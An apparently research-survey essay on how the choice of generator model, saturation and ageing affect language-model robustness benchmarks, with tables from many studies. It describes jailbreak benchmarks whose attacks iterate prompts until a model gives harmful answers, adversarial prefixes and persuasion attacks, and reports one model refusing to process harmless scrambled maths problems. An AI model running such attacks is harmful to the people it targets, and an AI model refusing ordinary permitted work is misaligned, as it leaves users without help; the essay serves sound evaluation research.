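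Perturbations normally keep the original benchmark's answers, which should remove much of this advantage. But invalid items could bring it back. If a generator doesn't notice that it has changed the correct answer, it may make the same mistake when it is tested and get credit for the stored answer, while models that notice the change are marked wrong.

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, tested whether the writer matters when the answers are reliable. Their benchmark describes business planning problems in words, and the target must write a program that finds the best plan. Optimisation software calculates the correct result in advance. GPT-5 wrote all the original descriptions. In resource allocation problems, it worked every number into the prose, while for the template problems it left gaps for a script to fill. Claude Opus 4.6 then rewrote the descriptions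 with the data and solutions unchanged. Each target tried 50 problems of each kind twice with each writer's text:

| Problems | Target | GPT-5's text | Claude's text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation | GPT-5-Nano | 55% | 58% | 0.69 |
| Resource allocation | GPT-5 | 96% | 99% | 0.37 |
| Resource allocation | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 90% | 0.023 |
| Templates | GPT-5-Nano | 67% | 71% | 0.54 |
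| Templates | GPT-5 | 89% | 86% | 0.50 |
| Templates | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 91% | 1.00 |

The only statistically significant change was a 7-point drop in Claude's score on the resource allocation text it wrote. Broken descriptions don't explain the drop, because GPT-5 failed only one of its 100 attempts on the same text. It therefore solved every problem at least once, and it could hardly have done that if Claude had left out or altered the numbers.

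Gao and colleagues take the loss as further evidence that models don't favour their own writing. The result counts against a large advantage, but it is weak evidence that Claude's text disadvantages Claude. With six comparisons, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about one in four even if the writer makes no difference. The seven extra failures could also come from as few as four problems, because each problem appears twice. The study can't rule out moderate effects for the other targets either. For GPT-5-Nano on resource allocation, the 95% interval runs from roughly a 7-point loss to a 13-point gain.

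Overlap between the models used to create perturbations and the models being tested is more worrying if the pipeline chooses perturbations because they fool a particular model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. It excludes from testing any model that helped create or tune the attacks. Some attacks query a model repeatedly until they find a prompt that succeeds against it, so testing that model could put it at an unfair disadvantage.

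The researchers discovered after testing that they had broken this rule. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its prompts, and the same model was among the eight targets under a slightly different name. They kept the results but warned that they might have overstated the model's vulnerability. If R is the share of its responses that were unsafe across the eleven attacks, removing the affected attack could lower R by at most (1 − R)/10, or 7 percentage points when R is 30%. They calculated that removing it wouldn't change the model's grade.

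But this calculation covers only one of the model's two roles. The researchers also used it, along with two other models, to choose the most effective settings for each attack, which could have made the other ten attacks more effective against it as well. Before testing begins for the next version, Maple and colleagues plan to compare the list of targets with a record of every model used in attacks or scoring. They will match models by their underlying files instead of the names companies give them.

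When a benchmark uses the newest model to write its perturbations, excluding the generator often leaves out the model people most want to test. *Silencer* instead combines questions from several generators, which reword one another's questions and help correct one another's answers. It gives more weight to questions from generators that agree better with the combined benchmark. This nearly eliminated the models' advantage on their own questions and raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. The method might work less well for perturbations written to mislead. With perturbations from several generators, a benchmark maker can also compare any two targets using only the items that neither of them wrote or helped select.

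## How fixed perturbations age as the tested models improve

A benchmark can stop being useful even if every generator gives the same result, because newer models may answer nearly all the perturbed questions correctly. Suppose three models from 2024 score 60%, 70% and 80%, whichever of two generators wrote the perturbations. Two years later, three new models score 98%, 99% and 99% on the old set. The benchmark can no longer show which new model is most robust, and swapping generators when testing the 2024 models could not have revealed that this would happen.

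Swapping the generator while testing the same models also can't show whether the new perturbations would still work on newer models. The 2024 models might fail 30 of 100 items in both the old and new sets because any off-topic sentence confuses them. A newer model that ignores most off-topic sentences might fail only 1 item in the old set but 12 in the new one, if the new generator's sentences are subtler. Researchers can find that difference only by testing the newer model on both sets.

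### When the best models tie

Suppose two targets answer 200 perturbed questions, and one fails 4 (2%) while the other fails 2 (1%). If they fail entirely different questions, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.69. Even if one target answered every question correctly, the other would have to fail at least 6 for the difference to be significant. Reliably telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% failure rate would take roughly 800 to 2,400 questions, depending on how many failures the targets share.

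Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the benchmark allows. If the best models tie at a much lower level, they call it stagnated, since better models may later pull apart. They measured how tightly scores bunch together with an index,

S = exp(−R²),

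where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, which treats 200 questions as about 14. If the best and fifth-best models scored 99% and 98% on 200 questions, the index would be 0.95 by their method but only 0.51 using all 200. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less (rank correlation 0.92).

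Saturation limits what a benchmark can show about new models, but it doesn't make the old conclusions wrong. If model B beat model A by 15 points on 1,000 valid perturbed questions in 2024, B was more robust to those perturbations, and that remains true even if every model scores 99% in 2026. The 2024 conclusion would be wrong if many items had incorrect stored answers, or if the judge had favoured B. Those faults would require correcting the published result, but a saturated benchmark only needs harder items to compare newer models.

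A score of 99% also shows only that the new models resist these particular perturbations, and others might still mislead them. Akhtar and colleagues note that when scores bunch together, the models may have mastered the task, or the test may be too coarse to detect their remaining weaknesses.

### Newer models on their predecessors' tasks

*AutoSciBench*, from October 2026, gives an example of how quickly a fixed test can become easier. Its software generates new scientific data-analysis tasks, not perturbations of existing questions, so we can't use its results to estimate how fast perturbations age.

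The generator first writes a concept, which specifies a scientific topic, a type of data and the analysis required. It then writes a recipe for turning the concept into a question, data files and a verified answer. In one example, the files list ion sizes and some classification rules, and the task is to identify the crystal structure of a compound of caesium, lead and bromine.

The same model that generated the task then tries to solve it several times. A judge checks whether the task has a clear answer and how often the attempts succeeded. If the task is unclear or too easy, the generator revises the recipe or the concept, for up to ten rounds in total. It also records lessons for later concepts. In one case, the solver could initially count DNA barcodes by counting the distinct sequences in a file. The revised task added sequencing errors, so one barcode could appear in several slightly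 different forms. All three attempts then counted the variants as separate barcodes.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each generated 50 tasks in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. The table shows ten models' accuracy in materials science, where a human-made test was available for comparison, and their average accuracy across all three fields.

| Model tested | Materials: human-made | Materials: by Opus 4.8 | Materials: by GPT-5.6 Sol | All fields: by Opus 4.8 | All fields: by GPT-5.6 Sol |
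|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 92.7 | 81.8 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 62.3 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 60.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 81.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.7 | 21.3 | 29.3 | 34.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.7 | 87.3 | 96.0 | 80.8 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.3 | 85.3 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
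| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94.7 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 63.8 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.7 | 66.0 | 76.0 | 60.6 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 69.6 | 84.7 |
| Average | 95.7 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 66.2 | 75.4 |

The human-made materials test is close to saturated. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored within 4 points of Claude Opus 5 on it but trailed by more than 60 points on either set of generated tasks. Some of the generated tasks may be harder because their answers are less clear. Two models rated the human-made materials questions 4.76 out of 5 for having a clear, checkable answer, compared with 3.49 for the tasks generated by Opus 4.8 and 3.93 for those generated by GPT-5.6 Sol.

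Newer models did much better than their predecessors on the tasks those predecessors had generated. Across the three fields, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 19.5 points on Opus 4.8's tasks, and GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 15.1 points on GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra already scores 94.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, which leaves little room to measure further progress with them.

However, these gains exaggerate how much the newer models had improved. Each generator revised its tasks until it often failed them, so its own score was low partly because of that selection. On the other company's tasks, Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 6.6 points, and Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.3. Even the older GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.8 points on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks. Similarly, if a perturbation benchmark selects items with an adversary model, a newer target may score higher partly because the items were not selected for its mistakes.

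The same selection weakens the finding that the better solver didn't write the harder tasks. Opus 4.8's tasks were clearly harder on average, but the evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was the better solver comes mainly from those tasks, which Opus 4.8 had selected against itself. On the two human-made tests, the models scored within 1.3 points of each other.

### Whether robustness comes with mastery

If models become robust simply by mastering a task, a perturbed benchmark will saturate at about the same time as the original questions. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models do become robust in this way to changes that preserve meaning. They suggest that a question that is easy enough for a model stays easy however it is presented. They conclude that researchers may need to spend less effort measuring robustness separately.

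The study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 versions, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random characters and two settings for output randomness. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

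Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, the models scored 95 to 97% and were robust on 81 to 94% of questions. If their errors had been independent at those success rates, they would have been robust on only 33 to 54%.

That comparison is easy to beat because it treats every question as equally difficult. Real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions, and giving the same wrong answer 24 times counts as robust. The 92.4% also reflects large differences between datasets, whose average scores range from 45% to 97%. It doesn't measure how well performance predicts robustness among models with similar scores on one dataset, where the link can be weak. On BoolQ, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

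Other evidence supports the argument for ordinary paraphrases. *Magenta* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to paraphrase the problems in AIME 2026, a US school mathematics competition. A model that solved 80% of the originals scored 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases, and one that solved 90% scored 3.3 points lower. When the models used the paper's system, which combines a language model with a proof checker, both solved every problem in both versions. But the competition has only 30 problems, so the first model's loss was three problems and the second's was one.

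#### Where the link breaks down

None of the 24 versions was adversarial, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) provides a counterexample. DeepSeek and CODI both scored 98% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. The researchers then used the models' parameters to find short prefixes that caused errors. With a five-token prefix, DeepSeek still scored 95%, but CODI, which reasons in internal numerical states instead of written steps, scored 7%.

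Those attacks are much stronger than a sentence that a generator writes without access to the target model's internals. But the distractions in *Breaking Focus* were ordinary sentences, and high scores on the original questions didn't protect those models either.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko et al., 2026) applied 13 rule-based changes to problems from two earlier AIME competitions, such as reversing the letters in each word or writing the text in a zigzag grid, and gave each model instructions for decoding the text. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, though both scored well on the originals. Decoding is an extra task that a model can fail even if it can do the mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled problems, so a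 more capable model can do badly on old perturbations for reasons unrelated to its ability to solve the original question.

Even within one model, the questions that are easiest for it aren't always the ones it answers most robustly. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, organised by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), asks entrants to predict whether a model that solves a mathematics problem will still solve altered versions. One entry, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026), estimated difficulty from models' internal activity. When a problem on which a model was robust was paired with one on which it wasn't, the robust one had the lower estimated difficulty 88% of the time in the competition's labelled set, but only 35% of the time in another set of mathematics problems.

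The reversal may come from the choice of changes. In the second set, one damaging type of rewrite was applied to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest. The competition's set also includes added premises that contradict the problem. These change the correct response, so they aren't perturbations in the sense used here. Still, Ishraq and colleagues show that the link between difficulty and robustness can depend on which changes researchers make, not just on how well models have learned the task.

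In image recognition, training for robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the ten most adversarially robust models in each of its categories with ordinary models. The robust models scored 4.6 to 15.1 points below the median ordinary model on unaltered images.

### Successive versions on old adversarial text

In *Robustness Over Time* (2026), Liu, Cong and colleagues tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. For classification tasks, they used largely fixed sets of adversarial instructions and questions. They also had models choose between correct answers and false ones written with Mistral-7B. Their jailbreak results are weaker evidence of how a fixed set ages, because the jailbreak methods adapt their prompts to each target.

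Updates didn't consistently improve robustness in any of the three families. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o resisted most jailbreak attacks better than earlier versions and was better at rejecting false answers about dialogues and factual questions. But it was worse at rejecting false summaries and at many classification tasks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) also found that Google's Gemma models generally improved over four generations, with Gemma 3 as an exception.

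Some of the declines that Liu and colleagues report have little to do with the perturbations. On one sentiment task with two possible answers, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 often failed to answer in the required format and scored only 18.9% on unaltered text, far below random guessing. The other two versions scored above 74%. On another task, the newest GPT-4 version scored 22.5 points below the oldest with adversarial instructions, but it scored 18.6 points below even with the original ones.

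In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. It became better at resisting jailbreaks but worse on three of the classification tasks. This suggests that an update can improve a model's resistance to one kind of adversarial text while weakening its resistance to another.

The Qwen results also suggest that the perturbations have aged. The adversarial questions came from AdvGLUE, a dataset built to mislead much smaller language models. Qwen models scored lower on these than on ordinary questions in 29 of 50 combinations of model and task. If the adversarial questions were no harder, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. By this count, the old questions have little clear effect on these models, though the count ignores the size of each difference.

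The study is good evidence that newer versions aren't automatically more robust, so a benchmark maker can't tell from release dates alone whether old perturbations have become too easy. It is weaker evidence about current models, because the newest GPT model it tested is from 2024.

### An early measure of ageing

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposed AdvScore, a measure for tracking whether a dataset stays adversarial as models improve. A question counts as adversarial only if skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer it correctly, so it doesn't qualify just because it is hard for everyone.

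AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker participants. The score for each question is then

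AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here μ is the skilled humans' probability of success minus the skilled models'. The term δ measures how much the experts' estimated chances of success differ, and it lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous. The term κ, between 0 and 1, raises the score of questions that separate participants well. A dataset's AdvScore is the average over its questions, and a negative value means the models do better than the people.

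Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using models released up to 2024. Their own dataset, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and an older set of trivia questions, TrickMe, scored 0.13. FM2, a fact-checking set, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, which requires combining two facts, scored −0.21. When they added models year by year from 2020, TrickMe was the most adversarial at first but declined sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022. AdvQA declined least, but its writers worked in 2023 with feedback from models of that time, which gave it an advantage over the older sets.

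AdvScore needs many human answers, so it is expensive to apply to thousands of perturbed questions. It also measures the difficulty of the whole question, not the effect of the perturbation. Suppose people answer 80% of the perturbed questions correctly, while a new model gets 98% of the originals and 88% of the perturbed versions right. The human margin is −8 points, so AdvScore would probably be negative, even though the perturbations still lower the model's score by 10 points. For a perturbation benchmark, researchers would also need to track D(m,G), the drop from the original score, for each new model.

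## Whether stable results justify skipping a refresh

Suppose a benchmark maker swaps in a newer generator, tests the same targets and gets much the same results. It is tempting to conclude that the benchmark can stay as it is. The full argument is:

1. The results agreed under an older generator and a stronger one.
2. The difference in strength between the two was large enough to matter.
3. Later generators will differ from these two in similar ways.
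4. So the benchmark needs no refresh.

Researchers who swap generators usually want to show only that a result isn't an artefact of the generator they used. Canesse and colleagues conclude only that their evaluation isn't overly sensitive to the choice of generator, and Qin and colleagues warn that other attackers might still change their results. For *EpiQAL*, the stronger generator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote somewhat harder questions in two of the three subsets. The researchers call the swap a preliminary check and draw no conclusions beyond their sample.

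The claim that no refresh is needed is stronger than the claim that results have been stable, because it also covers generators that nobody has tried. Nobody seems to have published a full argument from stable results to skipping a refresh, but there is a reasonable case for it.

### The case for leaving the benchmark alone

In a typical generator swap, *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) first used Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite factual claims with 15 persuasion techniques and measured how accurately automated fact-checkers judged the rewritten claims. It then repeated the attack with Llama-3-8B.

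| What the fact-checker sees | Original claims | Rewritten by Qwen | Rewritten by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 64.1% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| Claim and evidence | 89.4% | 72.6% | 72.7% |

Qwen's text caused the 16.8-point drop in the second row, and Llama's caused a nearly identical one, so the drop is unlikely to come from some peculiarity of Qwen's writing. But neither generator is clearly stronger, so we can't tell from this experiment how a stronger one would change the results.

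Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a repeated result supports a hypothesis when it eliminates a rival explanation that predicted something else. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen moving in water. One possible explanation was a drive inherent in pollen, but Brown then eliminated it by observing the same motion in powdered minerals. Similarly, swapping generators can eliminate the explanation that a result comes from a quirk of the old generator, but not an explanation that predicts the same result from both generators.

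Keeping the old perturbations also lets researchers compare a new target's score directly with the published ones, and it saves money. Little of the saving comes from writing the perturbations. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o cost $0.015 or $0.07 per input, depending on the procedure, to write text that misleads classifiers. At those prices, 5,000 perturbations would cost $75 to $350. Checking that the new items are valid and retesting every target can cost far more. A swap on a few hundred items avoids most of that expense.

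### Why two generators may agree

Another of Schupbach's examples shows how agreement can mislead. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure, the mesosome. Biologists later found that it appeared only with certain ways of preparing the sample, so it was an artefact. A second microscope would probably have shown it too with the same preparation. A generator swap likewise keeps the prompt, the source questions and the filter the same.

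Schupbach also discusses a calculation by the philosopher William Wimsatt. If two methods each mislead us 20% of the time, independently of each other, both mislead us only 4% of the time. But suppose that half of each method's failures come from a shared cause, such as a prompt that misleads both. They then fail together about 11% of the time, so the second method adds much less assurance.

#### Shared habits

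Generators from different companies often write similar text. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to 25 models and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a short advertisement for phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced some of the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may add less variety than people expect.

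Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated responses are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even when two answers to one request expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 0.8 in 20 to 32% of cases. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the effect without using a similarity score. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river.

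For a generator swap, it hardly matters whether the similarity comes from training or the shared prompt, because both generators receive the same prompt. In the earlier example about the atmosphere, the old and new generators' sentences both hint at oxygen by referring to breathing. If both sentences mislead the same targets, that shows the targets react consistently to one idea, but not how they would react to a different one.

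Models also make similar mistakes, so they could generate the same tempting wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

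Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others to almost anyone. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as agreeing on an error. So part of the 60% agreement may come from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as causes. But these figures are poor evidence that the three models work alike, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, which raises the correlation. If half of the events happen, random, unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have errors that correlate at 0.8.

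Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may standardise the language when they paraphrase a question, which makes the question easier. If two generators both do this, paraphrases from either one could make rewording look harmless, even if target models struggle with the untidy ways in which people reword questions.

#### Shared instructions

The prompt can have a large effect independent of the generator. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), a model trained on text written with the benchmark's own prompt led a comparison model by 45.64 points. When another generator, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the benchmark's reference texts with the same prompt, the lead was still 35.73 points. With a prompt in a different style, the lead fell to 28.33 points, and a third model trained on text written with that new prompt beat the former leader by 11.28 points.

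If the researchers had changed only the generator, they would have concluded that the leading model's advantage was mostly real. Changing the prompt showed that the advantage depended on the training text matching the test. The effect is probably smaller for perturbations, because most targets haven't trained on text from the benchmark's prompt. Still, changing the generator while keeping the prompt fixed can't show whether the prompt is responsible for a result.

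A shared filter can also create agreement if it removes the new generator's most misleading sentences.

### Whether the newer generator was stronger at this task

For a level conclusion, an equal average drop under both generators is evidence that the newer one was no stronger, at least with that prompt and those targets.

Conclusions about rankings avoid this difficulty. Suppose the new generator lowers every target's score by another ten points without changing their order. If the perturbations are valid, the larger drop shows that they are harder, so the unchanged order is much better evidence for keeping a published ranking than an experiment in which nothing changed.

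If the results didn't change with the new generator, the benchmark maker needs separate evidence that it can write harder perturbations. Its scores on other benchmarks aren't enough. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) ordered models by mathematical ability and had them try to persuade one another. Weaker targets gave in more often, but replacing a weak persuader with a strong one made little difference on simple questions. Chen and colleagues, however, found an eightfold difference between generators released within a few months of each other.

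*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) measured model strength before relying on it. The study used solutions from weak and strong models, so it had each model attempt difficult mathematics problems 20 times. The weak models solved 17 to 26% and the strong ones 42 to 50%, with none in between, which is a clear gap in the ability being studied. For a perturbation benchmark, the equivalent would be a clear gap in how often each generator's text misleads a separate set of targets.

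The choice of targets can hide a real difference between generators. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) ranked six persuaders, one of which used only trivial arguments. When language models played the person being persuaded, that persuader came first in one setup and second in the other. It came last when the target was built from an explicit probabilistic model of a person's beliefs. If almost any irrelevant sentence misleads a benchmark's targets, a generator that writes subtler ones has little room to score higher.

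### Predicting what later generators will do

Even a well-designed swap between two generators of different strength covers only a limited range. Let c be a generator's adversarial ability on an invented scale, measured independently of this benchmark, and let D be the drop it causes for one target. Here are two possible relationships:

D = 11

D = 11 + 30 / (1 + exp(−4(c − 5)))

In the first, ability makes no difference. In the second, the drop stays almost constant and then rises sharply around c = 5.

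| Generator ability c | Drop if ability makes no difference | Drop with a late rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 11.01 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 11.54 |
| 5 | 11.00 | 26.00 |
| 6 | 11.00 | 40.46 |

A researcher with generators at c = 1, 2 and 3 would measure about 11 points each time, whichever formula was true. More questions wouldn't solve the problem, because if the result changes on 14% of questions, as in the earlier worked example, detecting the difference between c = 1 and c = 3 would take about 110 million questions. Even between c = 1 and c = 4, it would still take about 38,000.

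The swap can rule out a more gradual rise. If we replace the 4 in the second formula with 1, the drop is still 26 points at c = 5, but it grows from 11.5 points at c = 1 to 14.6 at c = 3. An experiment with about 1,200 questions would probably detect that growth. Stable results across a wide range of ability therefore make a steady increase less likely. They are much weaker evidence against a sudden increase, which might occur if a generator became able to work out the specific mistake a target tends to make.

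#### Which curve is more realistic

Evidence is mixed on whether stronger generators keep producing better test items. *GEO-BENCH* found signs of a plateau, and *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories, got no better items from generators more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But upgrading the generator for *HellaSwag* made its questions far harder for the model that Zellers and colleagues tested.

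Sultana and colleagues expect their procedure to become more effective as language models improve, but they didn't test this. Their results include one rough comparison, in which Llama-3-70B was the target and either Llama itself or GPT-4o wrote the misleading text. The success rate was lower with GPT-4o on all five datasets, including toxic comments, where it was 53% instead of 86%. This doesn't show that GPT-4o was the weaker writer, because it also replaced Llama as the filter, and the researchers report that it was better at detecting changes in meaning.

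Because models are similar, agreement between today's generators is less informative, since they may all produce similar perturbations. But if models continue to converge, a later generator is more likely to produce the same results as its predecessors. How reliable this is depends on whether AI companies keep training their models in similar ways. A company that trained a model specifically to mislead others could break the pattern.

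Nimase and colleagues compared 15 ways of promoting a product to models that rank products, and found that results agreed less when the models were less alike. The order of the 15 methods was similar for every pair of language models, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. Correlations between the language models and a cross-encoder, a different type of model that scores how well a text matches a query, were only 0.17 to 0.59. Adding quotations helped a product with every language model but not with the cross-encoder. This experiment changed the target rather than the generator, but results that agree across the generators in a swap could also change with a generator that works differently.

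Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, identifies a gap in similar arguments about scientific models. Suppose several epidemiological models all predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease. The intervention's real-world success alone can't explain why the models agree. We must also assume that the models are good enough to predict whether it would succeed. Similarly, a future generator's behaviour can't explain why two current ones gave the same results without a further assumption that connects them, such as that a target's mistakes depend on the question and hardly at all on which generator writes the distraction. Researchers can test that assumption on current generators, but not on one that doesn't exist yet.

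### Failures last longer than findings of robustness

If a weak generator's sentence about breathing makes a model choose oxygen instead of nitrogen, the mistake is real. A better generator may find more mistakes, but this answer would still be wrong. The finding holds as long as the item is valid and the judge scored the answer correctly. If the model's answers vary from run to run, researchers also need to check that the failure recurs.

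A finding of robustness is different because it holds only for the perturbations that researchers tried. Let W(m) be target m's lowest score over all the generators that the benchmark's rules allow. For any one of those generators, G,

W(m) ≤ S(m,G).

If the target scored 78% on the published perturbations, its lowest score is at most 78%, apart from sampling error. It could be 77% or 40%. Adding another generator can only lower W(m) or leave it unchanged. For the same reason, if the published drop is 12 points, the hardest allowed perturbations would cause a drop of at least 12 points.

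Scores can also match across generators while the failures differ. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of image classifiers, recommends trying many attacks and counting the worst result for each image. In the earlier example with 200 questions, there were 122 that the target got right under both generators. Counting the worst result for each question therefore gives a score of 61%, compared with 70% and 66% for the generators separately. Some of that gap may be ordinary noise between sets.

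*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that resisting attacks designed without a particular defence in mind is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, both report that stronger adaptive testing has overturned published claims of robustness.

Rankings can still change despite this asymmetry. If model A scores 78% and model B scores 72% on the published perturbations, a stronger generator could reduce A to 50% and B to 65%. Both models' failures on the old set would remain real, but B would be more robust than A under the hardest perturbations tested.

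#### When the worst case isn't the aim

Some benchmarks estimate how well a model handles ordinary variation, such as a user including an irrelevant detail. These benchmarks aren't meant to find the lowest possible score, and a stronger generator may even make them less realistic.

Such estimates need an assumption that Jo and Wilson (2026) set out in *Position*. In the simplest version of their framework, the score on a question is the sum of the tested model's ability on that question, the effect of the wording, and random error. We can recover the ability only if the wording effects average to zero over the natural ways of asking the question. Benchmark makers usually include a single wording, and they don't know the full range of natural ones. Adversarial perturbations are designed to break the assumption.

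Whether to skip a refresh depends on what the perturbations are meant to represent. If they represent the stray details in ordinary questions, there is little reason to replace them whenever a better generator appears. There is more reason to do so if they represent attempts to mislead a model, because the people making those attempts can use the better generator too.

### Which conclusions can stand without a refresh

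The table assumes that the items are valid and that each conclusion concerns a particular version of the target.

| Published conclusion | How long it stands without a refresh |
|---|---|
| Model A fails these items | Indefinitely, with or without a swap |
| These perturbations lower A's score by 12 points | Indefinitely, as a result for this set |
| Perturbations of this kind lower A's score by about 12 points | Until a generator causes a clearly different drop |
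| A scores far higher than B | Until a generator reverses the order, which is less likely if the ranking has already survived harder perturbations |
| A scores slightly higher than B | Only as a result for this set, unless the lead is larger than the noise between sets |
| A is robust to perturbations of this kind | Until a stronger generator or a new prompt finds more failures |

Stable results after a generator swap are most useful for general claims about the size of a drop or about models with very different scores, because they give researchers a reason to believe that those claims extend beyond one generator. They add nothing to the first two conclusions in the table, which were already secure, and little to a claim of robustness.

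None of these conclusions automatically applies to a new target, and as targets improve, a benchmark can become uninformative even if its old results remain correct. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) inserted text into loops in which a model repeatedly processes its own output, and measured how often this switched the loop to a different state. The paper separates the claims that carry over to another model from those that need a new test.

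In one kind of loop, adversarial text caused a switch 54% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 38% with GPT-4.1-nano. Meaningless filler text caused a switch 18% of the time with both. Adversarial text therefore had more effect than filler with both models, but the size of the effect differed between them. The researchers apply their detailed measurements only to GPT-4o-mini until someone repeats them on GPT-4.1-nano.

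None of this implies that a swap stays useful for a fixed number of months. A new model with higher exam scores doesn't necessarily make an old swap obsolete, but a model that writes much more misleading text could make even a recent one obsolete.

### The cost of refreshing without evidence of change

Someone who wants to keep the old perturbations can reply that these doubts always apply to every benchmark. There is always a chance that a later generator would behave differently, so that possibility alone can't justify a refresh each time a company releases a model. A refresh also has drawbacks besides its cost.

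A refresh can change the results by chance. Suppose model A's lead over model B would average 1 point over many sets of perturbations from the same generator, with a standard deviation of 2 points from one set to the next. B would then come out ahead on about 31% of new sets. A refresh would reverse about three of ten such pairs, even if the new generator were as strong as the old one. Canesse and colleagues saw several such reversals among closely matched methods when they regenerated their prompts. Readers could easily mistake these changes for evidence that one model had become more robust than another.

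Each new set also brings its own invalid items. Researchers may have found and reported many of the old set's mistakes over years of use, and replacing it discards that work. The old published scores also can't be compared directly with new ones unless researchers test some of the same models on both sets.

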